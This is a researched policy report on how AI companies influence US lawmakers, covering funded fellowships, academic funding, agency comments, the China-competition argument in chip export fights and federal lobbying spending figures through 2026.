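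Fellows more plausibly affect which risks lawmakers think about. In 2023 some experts told Bordelon they feared that technology-funded staff would distract Congress from rules on biased, discriminatory or inaccurate systems. That concern applies to both company and philanthropic money, which are not fully separate. Open Philanthropy was an early backer of OpenAI, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?*, and Horizon gave AAAS $150,000 to help launch its AI fellowship.

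Horizon's fellows seem to stay in policy or public service. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a page recommending the institute to donors, reports that 100 per cent did so after finishing. That would answer Kosar's objection about turnover, but it would also prolong whatever influence the funders have.

### Money for university research

Lawmakers who distrust company briefings can ask academics, but AI companies pay for much academic research too. They fund laboratories and doctoral students, sponsor conferences and employ professors part-time. They also own the computing power needed to study large models. *The Grey Hoodie Project*, a 2020 study cited by Casper and colleagues, found that a large majority of computer science professors had at some point worked for big technology companies or taken their money. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20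 organisations with the most papers accepted in 2023 at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

Companies can benefit by supporting people who already agree with them, one interviewee told Wei and colleagues, so they don't need to change anyone's conclusions. They invite such academics onto advisory boards, endow their chairs or pay for relief from teaching, which helps the academics' views reach more people. Hall and Deardorff's theory describes lobbying in the same way, as a subsidy to lawmakers who already share the lobbyist's goals.

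Another interviewee recalled a conversation at FAccT, an academic conference on fairness and accountability in computing, among a small group of people who were very critical of corporate influence. A large share of them had at some time been affiliated with DeepMind. The story suggests that such ties are common and that researchers who have them can still criticize corporate influence.

Republicans and Democrats in Congress may already rely on different research. Tran and colleagues cite a 2025 study in *Science* which found that, of the papers congressional committees and think tanks rely on, only 5 per cent had been cited by both the Republican and the Democratic side. Company funding can shape what research exists on AI, but it would be hard to trace a bill's failure to that funding.

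### What interviews and news reports can show

Two studies have tried to map these channels as a whole. Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with experts who did not work for a developer of general-purpose models at the time. They showed each expert a table of possible mechanisms and asked which mattered most in AI policy. Experts named agenda-setting in 15 interviews, advocacy in 13, academic capture in 10 and information management, which mostly means withholding important facts, in 9.

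These counts show what interviewees thought, not how often companies used a channel or whether it worked. The sample was not random, the table may have prompted some answers, and only two interviews were with current or former congressional staff. Wei was a fellow at RAND, a think tank that has hosted Horizon fellows. Most interviewees worried that capture would produce weak rules or none, but most did not believe American AI policy was already captured.

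In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 mechanisms of capture, from bribery to hype, and looked for them in 100 news articles. Researchers had shared 25 of the articles in a private forum. The other 75 were Reuters reports from around the time of the negotiations on the European Union's AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. The team found 249 instances of the mechanisms. The most common kinds were attempts to shape public discussion and the evasion of existing laws. Sixteen articles contained the argument that regulation stifles innovation.

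Two people coded each article independently, then settled their differences by discussion. They had initially chosen identical mechanisms for 21 articles, partly overlapping ones for 44 and none in common for 35. The choice of articles also strongly affected the results, since lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the forum's articles and 3 per cent of the Reuters ones. News coverage omits what journalists don't learn about, including most private briefings. An article that mentions lobbying counts as an instance even if the lobbying failed, so the total is weak evidence of capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense. Birhane and colleagues make no causal claim, and the events they chose took place outside the United States.

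### Written comments to agencies

Comments to federal agencies leave a much fuller record. Agencies must normally invite and consider public comments before they finalize a rule. Tran and colleagues collected 13,698 comments from 40 AI dockets, the files that agencies keep on a proposal or a request for information. After excluding very short comments and mass campaigns, they used a language model to extract the citations from the remaining 2,664.

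In comments of equal length, universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did, civil society groups 2.3 times as many and trade associations 1.7 times as many. Universities cited research articles at roughly eight times the rate businesses did. Information capture, in which companies swamp regulators with technical material, would produce the reverse pattern. Information overload also came up in only one of the 17 interviews. Together, these findings are good evidence that AI companies do not capture policy through comments alone.

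Companies may still be using information to their advantage. Trade associations, which usually represent businesses, cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of businesses themselves, so companies may be leaving the arguments that cite sources to them. Citation counts also omit a company's unsourced statements about its own models, which outsiders are least able to check.

Businesses were no more likely than other groups to cite their own work. Thirty-eight organisations, including 13 civil society groups and 10 businesses, made 55 per cent of all self-citations. When businesses cited themselves, 64 per cent of the citations were to work that had not passed peer review, compared with 39 per cent for universities.

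Tran and colleagues did not measure whether any comment changed a rule. They review earlier research on federal rules in general, which found that businesses had disproportionate influence over final texts. A 2026 study of 854 rules gives reason for caution about that finding, because about two-thirds of the agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

### Does asking for evidence delay rules?

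Businesses that cite little evidence often ask lawmakers to wait for more, which Tran and colleagues call a potential delaying tactic. Politicians and academics also demand "evidence-based" policy. Governor Gavin Newsom did so in 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, a California safety bill for frontier models. Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress had written to him that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models. Martin Casado of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz wanted to keep existing rules until researchers understood how much danger AI adds to that of other computer systems. Seventeen researchers asked for a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*. A costly rule aimed at the wrong danger could do harm and be hard to repeal.

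Casper and colleagues reply that waiting will not produce neutral evidence. Companies decide what to disclose, some harms are hard to measure, and a new kind of disaster leaves no data until it happens. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it exploded. They also compare today's arguments with those of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries. In 1965, a cancer doctor told Congress not to act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". They propose starting with rules that generate evidence, and list 15 aims for such rules. They add that five of the seventeen researchers had commercial ties that the article did not disclose, among them a vice president at Meta and founders of AI companies. The article later gained a note that several authors had unlisted affiliations, without naming them.

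The undisclosed ties are a fair reason for suspicion, but the resemblance to the tobacco industry's arguments proves less, because honest and paid sceptics may say the same things. Casper and colleagues warn against treating everyone who makes the argument as one camp. The seventeen also called for incident reporting and monitoring, but did not specify a role for regulators. A better test of sincerity is whether someone who asks for more evidence will support requiring developers to provide it. Newsom supported such a requirement a year after the veto by signing SB 53.

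Dickinson draws the opposite lesson from the companies' superior knowledge, arguing that legislating in haste invites capture because lawmakers who know they lack expertise turn to the dominant companies for help. This is a serious objection to detailed technical rules, but it has less force against a duty to disclose, which would make lawmakers less dependent on what the companies choose to tell them.

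## How has competition with China been used to argue about AI rules?

AI companies and their allies often tell Congress that strict rules at home would let China take the lead in AI. The argument predates ChatGPT. In 2018 Facebook was ready to use it against being broken up. People who want more regulation also invoke China, most successfully when they ask for limits on chip sales.

### From Facebook's notes to a national commission

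On 10 April 2018 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, testified in the Senate after a leak of users' data, and an Associated Press photographer photographed his notes. If a senator asked about breaking up Facebook, Zuckerberg was to call American technology companies a "key asset for America" and say that a break-up "strengthens Chinese companies", according to Bloomberg Law's *How Zuckerberg Planned to Rebut Questions About Facebook Breakup* (2018). *Mark Zuckerberg's Own Data Disclosed After Senate Hearing* reported that he didn't use the line because Senator Lindsey Graham asked whether Facebook was a monopoly but didn't press him on a break-up.

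Quartz's *Zuckerberg's talking points* quotes Zuckerberg as saying aloud that Chinese internet companies are a "strategic and competitive threat" that American technology policy should take into account. He also told senators that American companies needed room to innovate in areas such as face recognition, or they would fall behind Chinese competitors. The notes show that Facebook had prepared the argument for a question about its own market power, though he may also have believed it.

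Four months later Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. Its *Final Report* lists 15 members. Safra Catz ran Oracle, Andrew Jassy ran Amazon's cloud business, Andrew Moore headed AI at Google's cloud business, and Eric Horvitz was a senior scientist at Microsoft. Two more members ran or had founded investment firms, and the rest came mainly from research institutes, universities and government. Inside Trade's *National Security Commission on AI approves final report* (2021) described the members as largely technology executives, which is a slight overstatement. The companies had a stake in the commission's work. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle all sought a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion during those years, and the commission was advising the Pentagon to adopt AI faster.

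At first, the commission worked mostly in private. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, sued for its records in September 2019. A federal judge ruled that December that the commission had to answer freedom-of-information requests, and in June 2020 that it also had to open its meetings and publish its papers. In March 2021, Schmidt, Work and colleagues (2021) told two House subcommittees in *Joint Written Testimony* that the commission had "operated in a transparent manner", but didn't mention that a court had ordered part of that transparency.

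Their testimony warned that China had the "might, talent, and ambition" to overtake the United States in AI within a decade. They asked the government to:

- raise non-defence spending on AI research to $32 billion a year by 2026;
- pay for chip factories and stay at least two generations ahead of China in chipmaking;
- coordinate export controls on chipmaking equipment with allies;
- set up a technology council under the vice president and an academy to train digital staff for the government.

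The testimony proposed no general safety duties for private AI developers. It recommended making AI more reliable through research, better testing at the Pentagon and a senior official for responsible AI in each agency. Its binding proposals for companies mainly concerned foreign purchases, ownership and theft. However, Congress was hardly debating general safety duties yet, so their omission is weak evidence that the industry members kept them out.

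Schmidt and colleagues thanked Congress for having already adopted "a number" of recommendations in the defence act for 2021. That act set up a task force to plan shared computing for AI researchers and moved the Pentagon's AI centre closer to the department's top leadership. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided about $52 billion for the semiconductor industry. Congress never created the academy or the council, and research spending stayed far below $32 billion.

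The commission drafted legislative text as well as advice, so its recommendations are unusually easy to trace to the smaller provisions. The chip subsidies are harder to credit to the commission, because chipmakers were lobbying for them and a worldwide chip shortage had closed car factories. The commission's most visible effect on the agenda may be the $32 billion figure, which Senate leaders repeated in their 2024 AI roadmap. Schmidt founded a private organisation, the Special Competitive Studies Project, to continue the commission's work after it closed in 2021.

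### The argument against domestic rules

Facebook funded the American Edge Project, which went public in 2020. The group recruited former national-security officials as advisers and paid for advertising and polls. One of its main targets was the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, a bill to stop the largest platforms from favouring their own products. The group argued that weakening American technology companies would help China. It later made a similar argument about AI, urging policymakers to support American open-source models like those Facebook's parent, Meta, was releasing.

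The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the platform bill by 16 votes to 6 in January 2022, but the full Senate never voted on it. American Edge wanted that result, but so did Amazon, Apple and Google, which lobbied against the bill themselves. Some senators also had doubts about its effects on privacy and content moderation. These events therefore don't show how much the China argument contributed to the outcome.

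In March 2025, OpenAI made competition with China central to its submission to the Trump White House, which had asked for ideas for a national AI plan. The submission said the American lead was narrowing and cited DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose R1 model had come close to OpenAI's best public model that January. OpenAI asked for relief from the hundreds of AI bills before state legislatures and offered a voluntary partnership with the federal government instead. It also asked the government to protect developers' right to train on copyrighted work. OpenAI wrote that "the race for AI is effectively over" if Chinese developers could use such data freely and American ones could not. OpenAI would have gained from this policy regardless of what China did, because newspapers and authors were suing it for training on copyrighted work.

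The White House's July plan, *Winning the Race*, told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when deciding on some funding, which resembles what OpenAI had asked for. But the White House had received more than 10,000 submissions, and in January, before OpenAI made its request, Trump had ordered officials to remove barriers to American AI leadership.

On 8 May 2025 the Senate Commerce Committee held a hearing called "Winning the AI Race". Its chair, Ted Cruz, asked what would happen if the United States made developers get European-style approval in advance. Sam Altman of OpenAI said it would be "disastrous". Two years earlier he had told another Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable models. Executives from Microsoft, the chipmaker AMD and the cloud company CoreWeave also testified. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said the country whose technology the rest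 of the world adopted would win the race.

Two weeks later the House passed a moratorium on state AI laws, but in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Supporters had relied heavily on competition with China to argue for the moratorium. Senators had reasons to reject it, such as child safety and the powers of their states, and the China argument didn't outweigh them.

### Does the argument hold up?

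Those who invoke China against safety rules rarely lay out every step. The full argument needs three premises:

1. Safety rules slow American developers down.
2. If American developers slow down, China takes the lead.
3. A Chinese lead would do more harm than the rules would prevent.

Some rules would slow developers more than others. A licence required before each release could delay a company by months, whereas California's SB 53 mostly required safety plans that the major developers were already publishing. Fifty different state laws would cost more to follow than one federal law, but that is as much a reason to pass a federal law as to have no rules at all.

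China itself regulates generative AI. Its Interim Measures, in force since August 2023, require companies that offer the public a service capable of influencing opinion to carry out a security assessment and register their algorithms. Regulators can order companies to suspend a service. Since September 2025 companies have also had to label AI-generated content. DeepSeek and its Chinese rivals made rapid progress at a time when China had several binding rules for developers and the United States had almost none. According to Stanford HAI's 2025 survey, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one on a widely used ranking by users fell from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025.

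This comparison refutes the claim that a country with binding AI rules cannot compete, but such rules may still burden companies. China's measures largely restrict political content and exempt models that companies don't offer to the public. Regulators also softened the first draft before issuing the measures, for example by asking companies to improve the accuracy of training data rather than guarantee it. The Chinese government seems to share some of the American companies' worry about the cost of regulation.

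*Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) gives some support to the fear that a slower American industry would lose its lead. It found strong economies of scale at the frontier, large first-mover advantages and high barriers for later entrants, so a lost lead might be hard to win back. But the paper compared companies, and the contest between countries also depends on chips, energy and talent. If advanced chips matter most, a few weeks of safety testing would reduce the American lead less than a large shipment of chips to China would.

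Weighing a Chinese lead against the harm that rules prevent is harder, because "losing" could mean a weaker army, lower sales, or a world that runs on Chinese software. Schmidt and colleagues were mainly concerned with military power, where a lasting Chinese advantage would be serious. But they also warned that unchecked use of AI weapons could cause unintended escalation, and that leaders would not adopt systems that often failed. Vipra and Korinek add that competition may push developers to release unsafe models quickly and spend less on safety research. If so, racing increases the harm that the rules are meant to prevent.

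The argument from competition with China is weakest against rules that would also protect an American lead. For instance, requiring companies to guard model weights against theft makes it harder for China to copy a model that an American company paid to train.

### The same argument for stricter rules

Anthropic answered the same White House request as OpenAI in March 2025 and also described a contest with China. It asked the government to expand its capacity to test models for national-security risks, tighten export controls on chips and improve security at AI laboratories. In July 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the United States "should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China", according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls*. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and sells no chips,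 so export controls would hurt its rivals with little direct harm to itself. OpenAI had the same kind of interest in the copyright rule.

Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train frontier models, draws the opposite conclusion. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, says that shutting American suppliers out of China gives Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, a protected market in which to grow and spread its own standards. "We cannot make the same mistake we made with 5G", he told House investigators in prepared remarks, referring to Huawei's success in mobile networks. On this view, America is safer if China buys American chips than if it becomes a self-sufficient rival. Nvidia would also gain directly from access to the Chinese AI market, which Huang valued at $50 billion in May 2025.

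Nvidia's results weaken the claim that sales keep China dependent. Sales to China of the H200, an older but still powerful chip, made up less than 1 per cent of the company's data-centre revenue in the quarter that ended in July 2026. EconoTimes reports that Chinese restrictions had kept Nvidia from selling all the H200 products its American licences covered. By turning away licensed chips, the Chinese government is already trying to avoid dependence. But Chinese companies evidently still want them. Records released by a House committee show licences for 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips, out of 3.4 million that companies had asked to send, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). It was unclear how many had arrived.

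### Nvidia and the GAIN AI Act

The US government repeatedly reversed its policy on chip sales to China in 2025. In April the Commerce Department told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20, a chip it had designed to fit earlier export limits, which in effect stopped the sales. In July, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had met Trump, the administration said it would grant the licences. In August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from the licensed sales. Beijing then discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20. In December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the much more capable H200, with the government taking 25 per cent of the revenue.

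Congress was considering tighter limits at the same time. The defence bill that the Senate passed in October 2025 included the GAIN AI Act, Senator Jim Banks's proposal to give American chip buyers priority over those in China and other countries of concern. Microsoft and Anthropic supported the measure, and as large buyers of computing power, both stood to gain from that priority. Nvidia said the bill would solve a problem that did not exist, because it had never deprived American customers of chips to supply foreign ones.

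Negotiators left the measure out of the final defence act that December. Nvidia had led the lobbying to remove it, with the White House's backing, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Banks later told Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million, by the senator's own figure, and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight his bill.

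This is better evidence of corporate influence than most disputes over AI bills offer. The Senate had passed the provision, Nvidia openly worked to remove it, and negotiators dropped it. But the House had not included it in its bill, and the White House might have opposed it without prompting from Nvidia. It's also unclear what persuaded the negotiators. Some may have been convinced by Huang's theory about Huawei, while others may have deferred to the president. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) describes Huang as having a personal relationship with the president.

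### The chip bills of 2026

Supporters of export controls tried again the next year with three bills. Roll Call and Faisal describe their main provisions.

| Bill | What it would do | Companies most affected |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Ban sales of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell to China for at least 18 months; give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips | Nvidia, AMD |
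| Chip Security Act | Require tracking of advanced chips sent abroad, and a report if they are diverted | Nvidia, AMD |
| MATCH Act | Press allies to match American limits on chipmaking equipment, with American controls on their companies if they refuse | ASML, Tokyo Electron |

The House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 0 in March 2026 to approve a version of the Chip Security Act. In July lawmakers moved to put all three measures into the defence bill, and Beijing objected (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). In September trade groups led by the Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI and Google, wrote to congressional leaders to keep the tracking bill out. They argued that "merely creating the impression" of more government control over American technology was harmful because foreign customers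 would stop trusting it. Anthropic was the notable exception to the industry's opposition.

Nvidia's political position worsened in November, when Huang acknowledged an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that had bought Nvidia chips. American officials accuse her of links to Chinese intelligence, which China denies. Prosecutors are investigating whether Megaspeed helped smuggle chips to China, and the company denies wrongdoing. Huang resigned, then returned to his post at Trump's urging.

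House members questioned Huang for 12 hours on 1 December. A senior Republican said afterwards that Huang had "recanted" his position that there was little or no smuggling (Curi, 2026, *Willful blindness*). Representative John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House's China committee, called Huang "very naive" about China. Representative Gregory Meeks, a Democrat, said the White House had advised Huang on his testimony and that the administration had asked Nvidia to donate towards the president's new ballroom.

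On 3 December Huang appeared before the Senate Banking Committee. Its chair, Tim Scott, had signalled his support for the chip bills for the first time that day, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal describes him as the last lawmaker whose approval the measures needed. "Losing this race is not an option", Scott told the hearing (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Cruz had also spoken of a race when he argued against rules for developers. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she wanted to rein in AI development generally, but that whatever people thought about that, she had never met an American who wanted China's military to use American AI.

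The House's final text of the defence bill, published on 8 December, includes all three measures. It would also require licences for remote access to AI chips, according to a former Biden official quoted in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026). The official said negotiators had softened the MATCH Act but kept a ban on several important tools. The bill would also keep Chinese vehicles off the American market until at least 2042, a provision General Motors and Toyota had lobbied for. Companies evidently find it easier to invoke China when the rule they want would shut out a competitor. The Business Times expected Congress to pass the package within days.

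The China argument doesn't easily explain this turn, because lawmakers had made it for the GAIN AI Act and lost. The Business Times attributes the new momentum to bipartisan criticism of Huang and of Nvidia's compliance with export law. The scandal can't explain all of it, since the committee's unanimous vote and the agreement to use the defence bill both came months earlier. It probably helped win the last approvals and made Nvidia's side harder to defend in public.

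The chip bills also show that members of both parties will support binding rules over the objections of most of the AI industry when they see a threat from China. None of the three bills would require developers to test models for safety. The leading proposals to require such testing, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill and the FRONTIER Act, had not reached a floor vote by September 2026, so no roll call shows how many members would reject the requirement for fear of China.

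## How much do AI companies spend on federal lobbying?

Meta reported $26.29 million in federal lobbying for 2025, more than any other company in any industry. OpenAI and Anthropic, which mainly develop frontier models, each reported about $3 million, but their spending is rising much faster than Meta's. These totals cover all of each company's federal lobbying, including any on subjects unrelated to AI.

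### Spending since 2017

In 2017 Google reported spending about $18 million on federal lobbying, Amazon about $13 million, Facebook (now Meta) about $11.5 million and Microsoft about $8.5 million. Little of this can have concerned rules for AI developers. By 2020 Facebook was spending nearly $20 million a year and Amazon about $18 million.

Google's reported lobbying spending fell from $21.2 million in 2018 to $11.8 million in 2019 and $7.5 million in 2020. Part of the drop came from a change in what Google reported, according to the Tech Transparency Project's *Google 'Shell Game' Shields Executive Lobbying from Public View*. A company with in-house lobbyists normally has to report its executives' lobbying costs too, including a share of their pay. In early 2020 Google moved its in-house lobbyists into a subsidiary, Google Client Services. The executives didn't work for the subsidiary, so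 Google stopped reporting their lobbying. Bloomberg Law's *Google Finds Workaround for Lobbying Rules That Omits Big Bosses* (2025) reported that Google's leaders had been tired of coming first in the spending rankings.

Google says the subsidiary complies with the law and attributes the drop to a reorganisation and the pandemic. It had also dismissed 12 outside lobbying firms, but it had paid them only $1.8 million in 2018. William Luneburg, a law professor who co-edited a manual on the disclosure act, told the Tech Transparency Project that the act doesn't permit the arrangement. The missing sums could be large, since chief executive Sundar Pichai's pay was nearly $226 million in 2022 and a week of his lobbying that year would have added at least $4.3 million. Google's totals since 2020 are probably too low to compare fairly with those of companies that include their executives.

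The table below gives spending since ChatGPT's release, in millions of dollars. Axios (2025) compiled most of the 2023 and 2024 figures from the filings. The 2025 figures for the four largest spenders come from Bloomberg, via *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* (2026). Nvidia's come from *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories*, an analysis by Issue One, which campaigns against the influence of money in politics.

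| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January–March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 19.3 | 24.2 | 26.3 | 7.1 |
| Amazon | 17.8 | 17.6 | 17.9 | 4.4 |
| Google | 12.0 | 12.1 | 13.1 | 2.9 |
| Microsoft | 9.0 | 9.5 | 9.4 | 2.6 |
| Nvidia | 0.6 (with December 2022) | 0.6 | 5.0 | 1.3 |
| OpenAI | 0.3 | 1.8 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Anthropic | – | 0.7 | 3.1 | 1.6 |

Amazon, Google and Microsoft have barely changed their lobbying spending since 2023. Nvidia's rose nearly eightfold in 2025, when it was fighting the GAIN AI Act. Senator Banks later said Nvidia had spent $5 million against his bill, but that figure matches the company's total for the whole year, on all subjects. *As Washington Debates Major Tech and AI Policy Changes* (Minkin, 2025) reports that Nvidia spent $1.6 million of that total in the first half of the year, months before the Senate passed the measure. Nvidia probably spent much less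 than $5 million on the bill itself.

Anthropic spent more than $3.5 million in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). OpenAI spent $1.2 million in the second quarter, its highest quarterly total up to then.

From July to September 2026, the latest period reported, Meta again spent the most on federal lobbying among the big technology companies, at $5.9 million (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). Meta spent about $19 million in the first nine months of the year, slightly less than in the same months of 2025.

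Lobbying spending by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia rose sharply in that quarter, but sources disagree about the total. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO) puts it at about $7.5 million, 61 per cent more than a year earlier, in *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). *Nvidia, Anthropic dhe OpenAI shënojnë tremujorin rekord të lobimit në Uashington* (2026), a report by the Albanian news site 24 Orë, gives nearly $6 million and describes the quarter as a record for each company. POGO's growth rate implies about $6.1 million for the previous quarter, when the three companies' own totals came to only $4.4 million. POGO may have counted the fees of outside lobbying firms twice, in which case the lower figure is closer to what the companies spent.

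Other industries have been spending more too. Total reported federal lobbying spending grew by about half, from $3.52 billion in 2017 to $5.33 billion in 2025, according to LegiList's *Federal Lobbying Disclosure Data*. Meta's spending more than doubled over the same period.

### How many lobbyists work on AI?

The most widely used count of AI lobbyists comes from Public Citizen, a consumer group that wants Congress to regulate AI. *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026) counts every lobbyist whose reports filed with the House mentioned artificial intelligence, autonomous vehicles or data centres at least once in the year.

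| Year | Lobbyists who reported AI work | Share of all federal lobbyists |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,311 | 11% |
| 2021 | 1,269 | 10% |
| 2022 | 1,332 | 11% |
| 2023 | 2,210 | 17% |
| 2024 | 3,101 | 24% |
| 2025 | 3,570 | 26% |

A lobbyist who spends the year on hospital payments and mentions AI once counts as much as one who works only on AI. The search also misses some relevant work, such as lobbying on data centres that is described in a report as "energy infrastructure". Some of the growth probably comes from relabelling. *Once a Niche Topic in Federal Lobbying*, an OpenSecrets analysis published by Truthout, found that military contractors had added mentions of AI to their existing lobbying on missiles, ships and aircraft. Keenan Austin Reed, who runs a lobbying firm, told Bloomberg Government that "every client has AI embedded now". Relabelling is unlikely to explain the whole increase,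 because the number of clients also rose from just over 300 to more than 1,000 in three years.

One lobbyist often works for several clients, so Tanglis and O'Grady also counted each pairing of a lobbyist with a client. There were 1,672 pairs in 2022 and 6,110 in 2025. Companies and their trade groups accounted for 5,016 of the 2025 pairs, or 82 per cent. Unions, universities, advocacy groups and other non-corporate clients made up the rest.

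Most of these clients don't develop AI models. The US Chamber of Commerce had the most AI lobbyists, 91, followed by Microsoft with 63, Meta with 55 and Intuit, which sells tax and accounting software, with 51. The 31 clients with the most AI lobbyists include Walmart, Netflix and the American Hospital Association, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Software and services companies made up less than a third of the corporate pairs, although the industry classification counts Meta and Google as media companies instead.

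Public Citizen's count of lobbyists can't establish its conclusion that the growth in lobbying has "effectively throttled" federal regulation of AI. A hospital group in the count may want Medicare to pay for AI diagnosis and have no view on frontier models, and some of the lobbyists work for groups that want stricter rules. The numbers also began to rise in 2023, when members of Congress were introducing many more AI bills, which would give companies a reason to hire lobbyists.

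Among the largest companies, Alphabet (Google's parent), Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI together paid for 324 lobbyists in the second quarter of 2026, according to Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026). Alphabet had 111 of them and Meta 86. These lobbyists worked on any issue that mattered to the companies, not only AI.

### Two totals for Alphabet

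Bloomberg and Issue One both worked from the public filings, but for 2025 Bloomberg gives Alphabet $13.10 million and Issue One gives $16.62 million.

The quarterly reports that Google Client Services filed for itself add up to $13.12 million, which matches Bloomberg's figure within rounding. The subsidiary reported $3.0 million for the first quarter (Axios, 2025), $3.17 million for the second (Quiver Quantitative, a data service), $3.6 million for the third (Axios, *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up*, 2025) and $3.35 million for the fourth (Quiver Quantitative).

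Issue One doesn't explain the other $3.5 million. It may be fees paid to outside lobbying firms. Off Hill Strategies' *Lobbying Report* (2026), for example, shows $50,000 in income from Google Client Services in one quarter. But Meta also pays outside firms, and Issue One's figure for Meta is identical to Bloomberg's, which suggests that Issue One didn't add such fees for every company.

A more likely explanation is that Issue One included other Alphabet-owned companies that file separately. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, lobbies in its own name, and Tanglis and O'Grady combined its lobbying with Google's. If Issue One also counted such companies, both totals are correct, because Bloomberg's covers Google's main lobbying operation while Issue One's covers the corporate group. Neither total includes the time of Google's executives.

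The choice can also distort a trend. For the second quarter of 2026, Issue One reported $5.3 million for Alphabet, while Axios reported $3.57 million for Google. A reader who compared Issue One's figure with an Axios figure from the year before would see a large increase that didn't happen.

### From $71 million to $130 million

Published totals for the industry differ even more. Issue One counts $71 million in 2025 for eight companies: Alphabet, ByteDance, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Snap and X. It leaves out Amazon, the second-largest spender in technology, Apple and Anthropic. It includes $8.3 million from ByteDance, in a year when the company was fighting a law that would force it to sell TikTok or leave the United States.

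Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Fuels Tech's $109 Million Lobbying Surge to Woo Trump* (2026) puts lobbying spending by a broader set of technology companies at $109 million. Adding just Amazon and Anthropic to Issue One's eight companies would raise their total to about $92 million, so most of the difference between the two figures comes from which companies are counted.

Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* found that outside lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI work in 2025. The analysis excluded reports that companies filed for themselves, which cover most of what Meta or Google spends, but it included clients from every industry. If a report mentioned AI along with other subjects, Bloomberg counted the whole fee. Its search terms were also broad and included "robotics", "internet of things" and "smart glasses".

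Public Citizen's *Robo-Trump* (2025) gives one of the broadest counts, reporting that all electronics and internet businesses spent $314 million on federal lobbying in the first nine months of 2025.

| Source | Amount for 2025 | Whose spending | Which subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue One | $71 million | Eight technology companies | All |
| Bloomberg Government, company totals | $109 million | A broader set of technology companies | All |
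| Bloomberg Government, AI analysis | Almost $130 million | Clients of outside lobbying firms, in any industry | Any report that mentions AI, counted in full |
| Public Citizen | $314 million (nine months) | All electronics and internet businesses | All |

Adding the $109 million to the $130 million would count some fees twice. None of the four figures estimates what AI developers spent on AI policy. Frontier developers certainly spent less on it than the totals for their companies, but the filings don't show how much less.

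Issue One's totals also aren't directly comparable with each other, because its list of companies changes. It included seven companies for the first nine months of 2025, eight for the full year, and eleven plus trade associations in 2026. The 2026 group spent $41.8 million in the first half of that year, about 10 per cent more than the same group spent in the first half of 2025.

### Former officials

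Companies also hire people who used to work in Congress or the executive branch. Lobbying reports include each lobbyist's recent government posts. In Google's *Lobbying Report* (2026), one in-house lobbyist lists past jobs as counsel to Senators Mark Warner and Jon Tester and as head of legislative affairs at the federal cybersecurity agency.

Outside lobbying firms also employ people with government experience. BGR Group, which represents Nvidia and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, more than doubled its income from AI work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government. The head of its defence practice worked on relations with Congress in Trump's first White House. A partner at Forbes Tate, another firm with a large AI business, was once a senior adviser to Chuck Schumer, who led the Senate's work on AI in 2023 and 2024.

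Some of the most senior hires don't appear in the reports as lobbyists. Meta recruited a former Trump adviser as its president and vice chairman, and OpenAI hired another to lead its energy policy. Former Senator Kyrsten Sinema and former Representative Garret Graves chair the AI Infrastructure Coalition, a trade group launched in November 2025 whose members include Meta, Microsoft and Google. Sinema and Graves had both left Congress in January 2025. Federal law bars former senators from lobbying Congress for two years and former House members for one, but it lets them advise a client or lead a coalition during that time.

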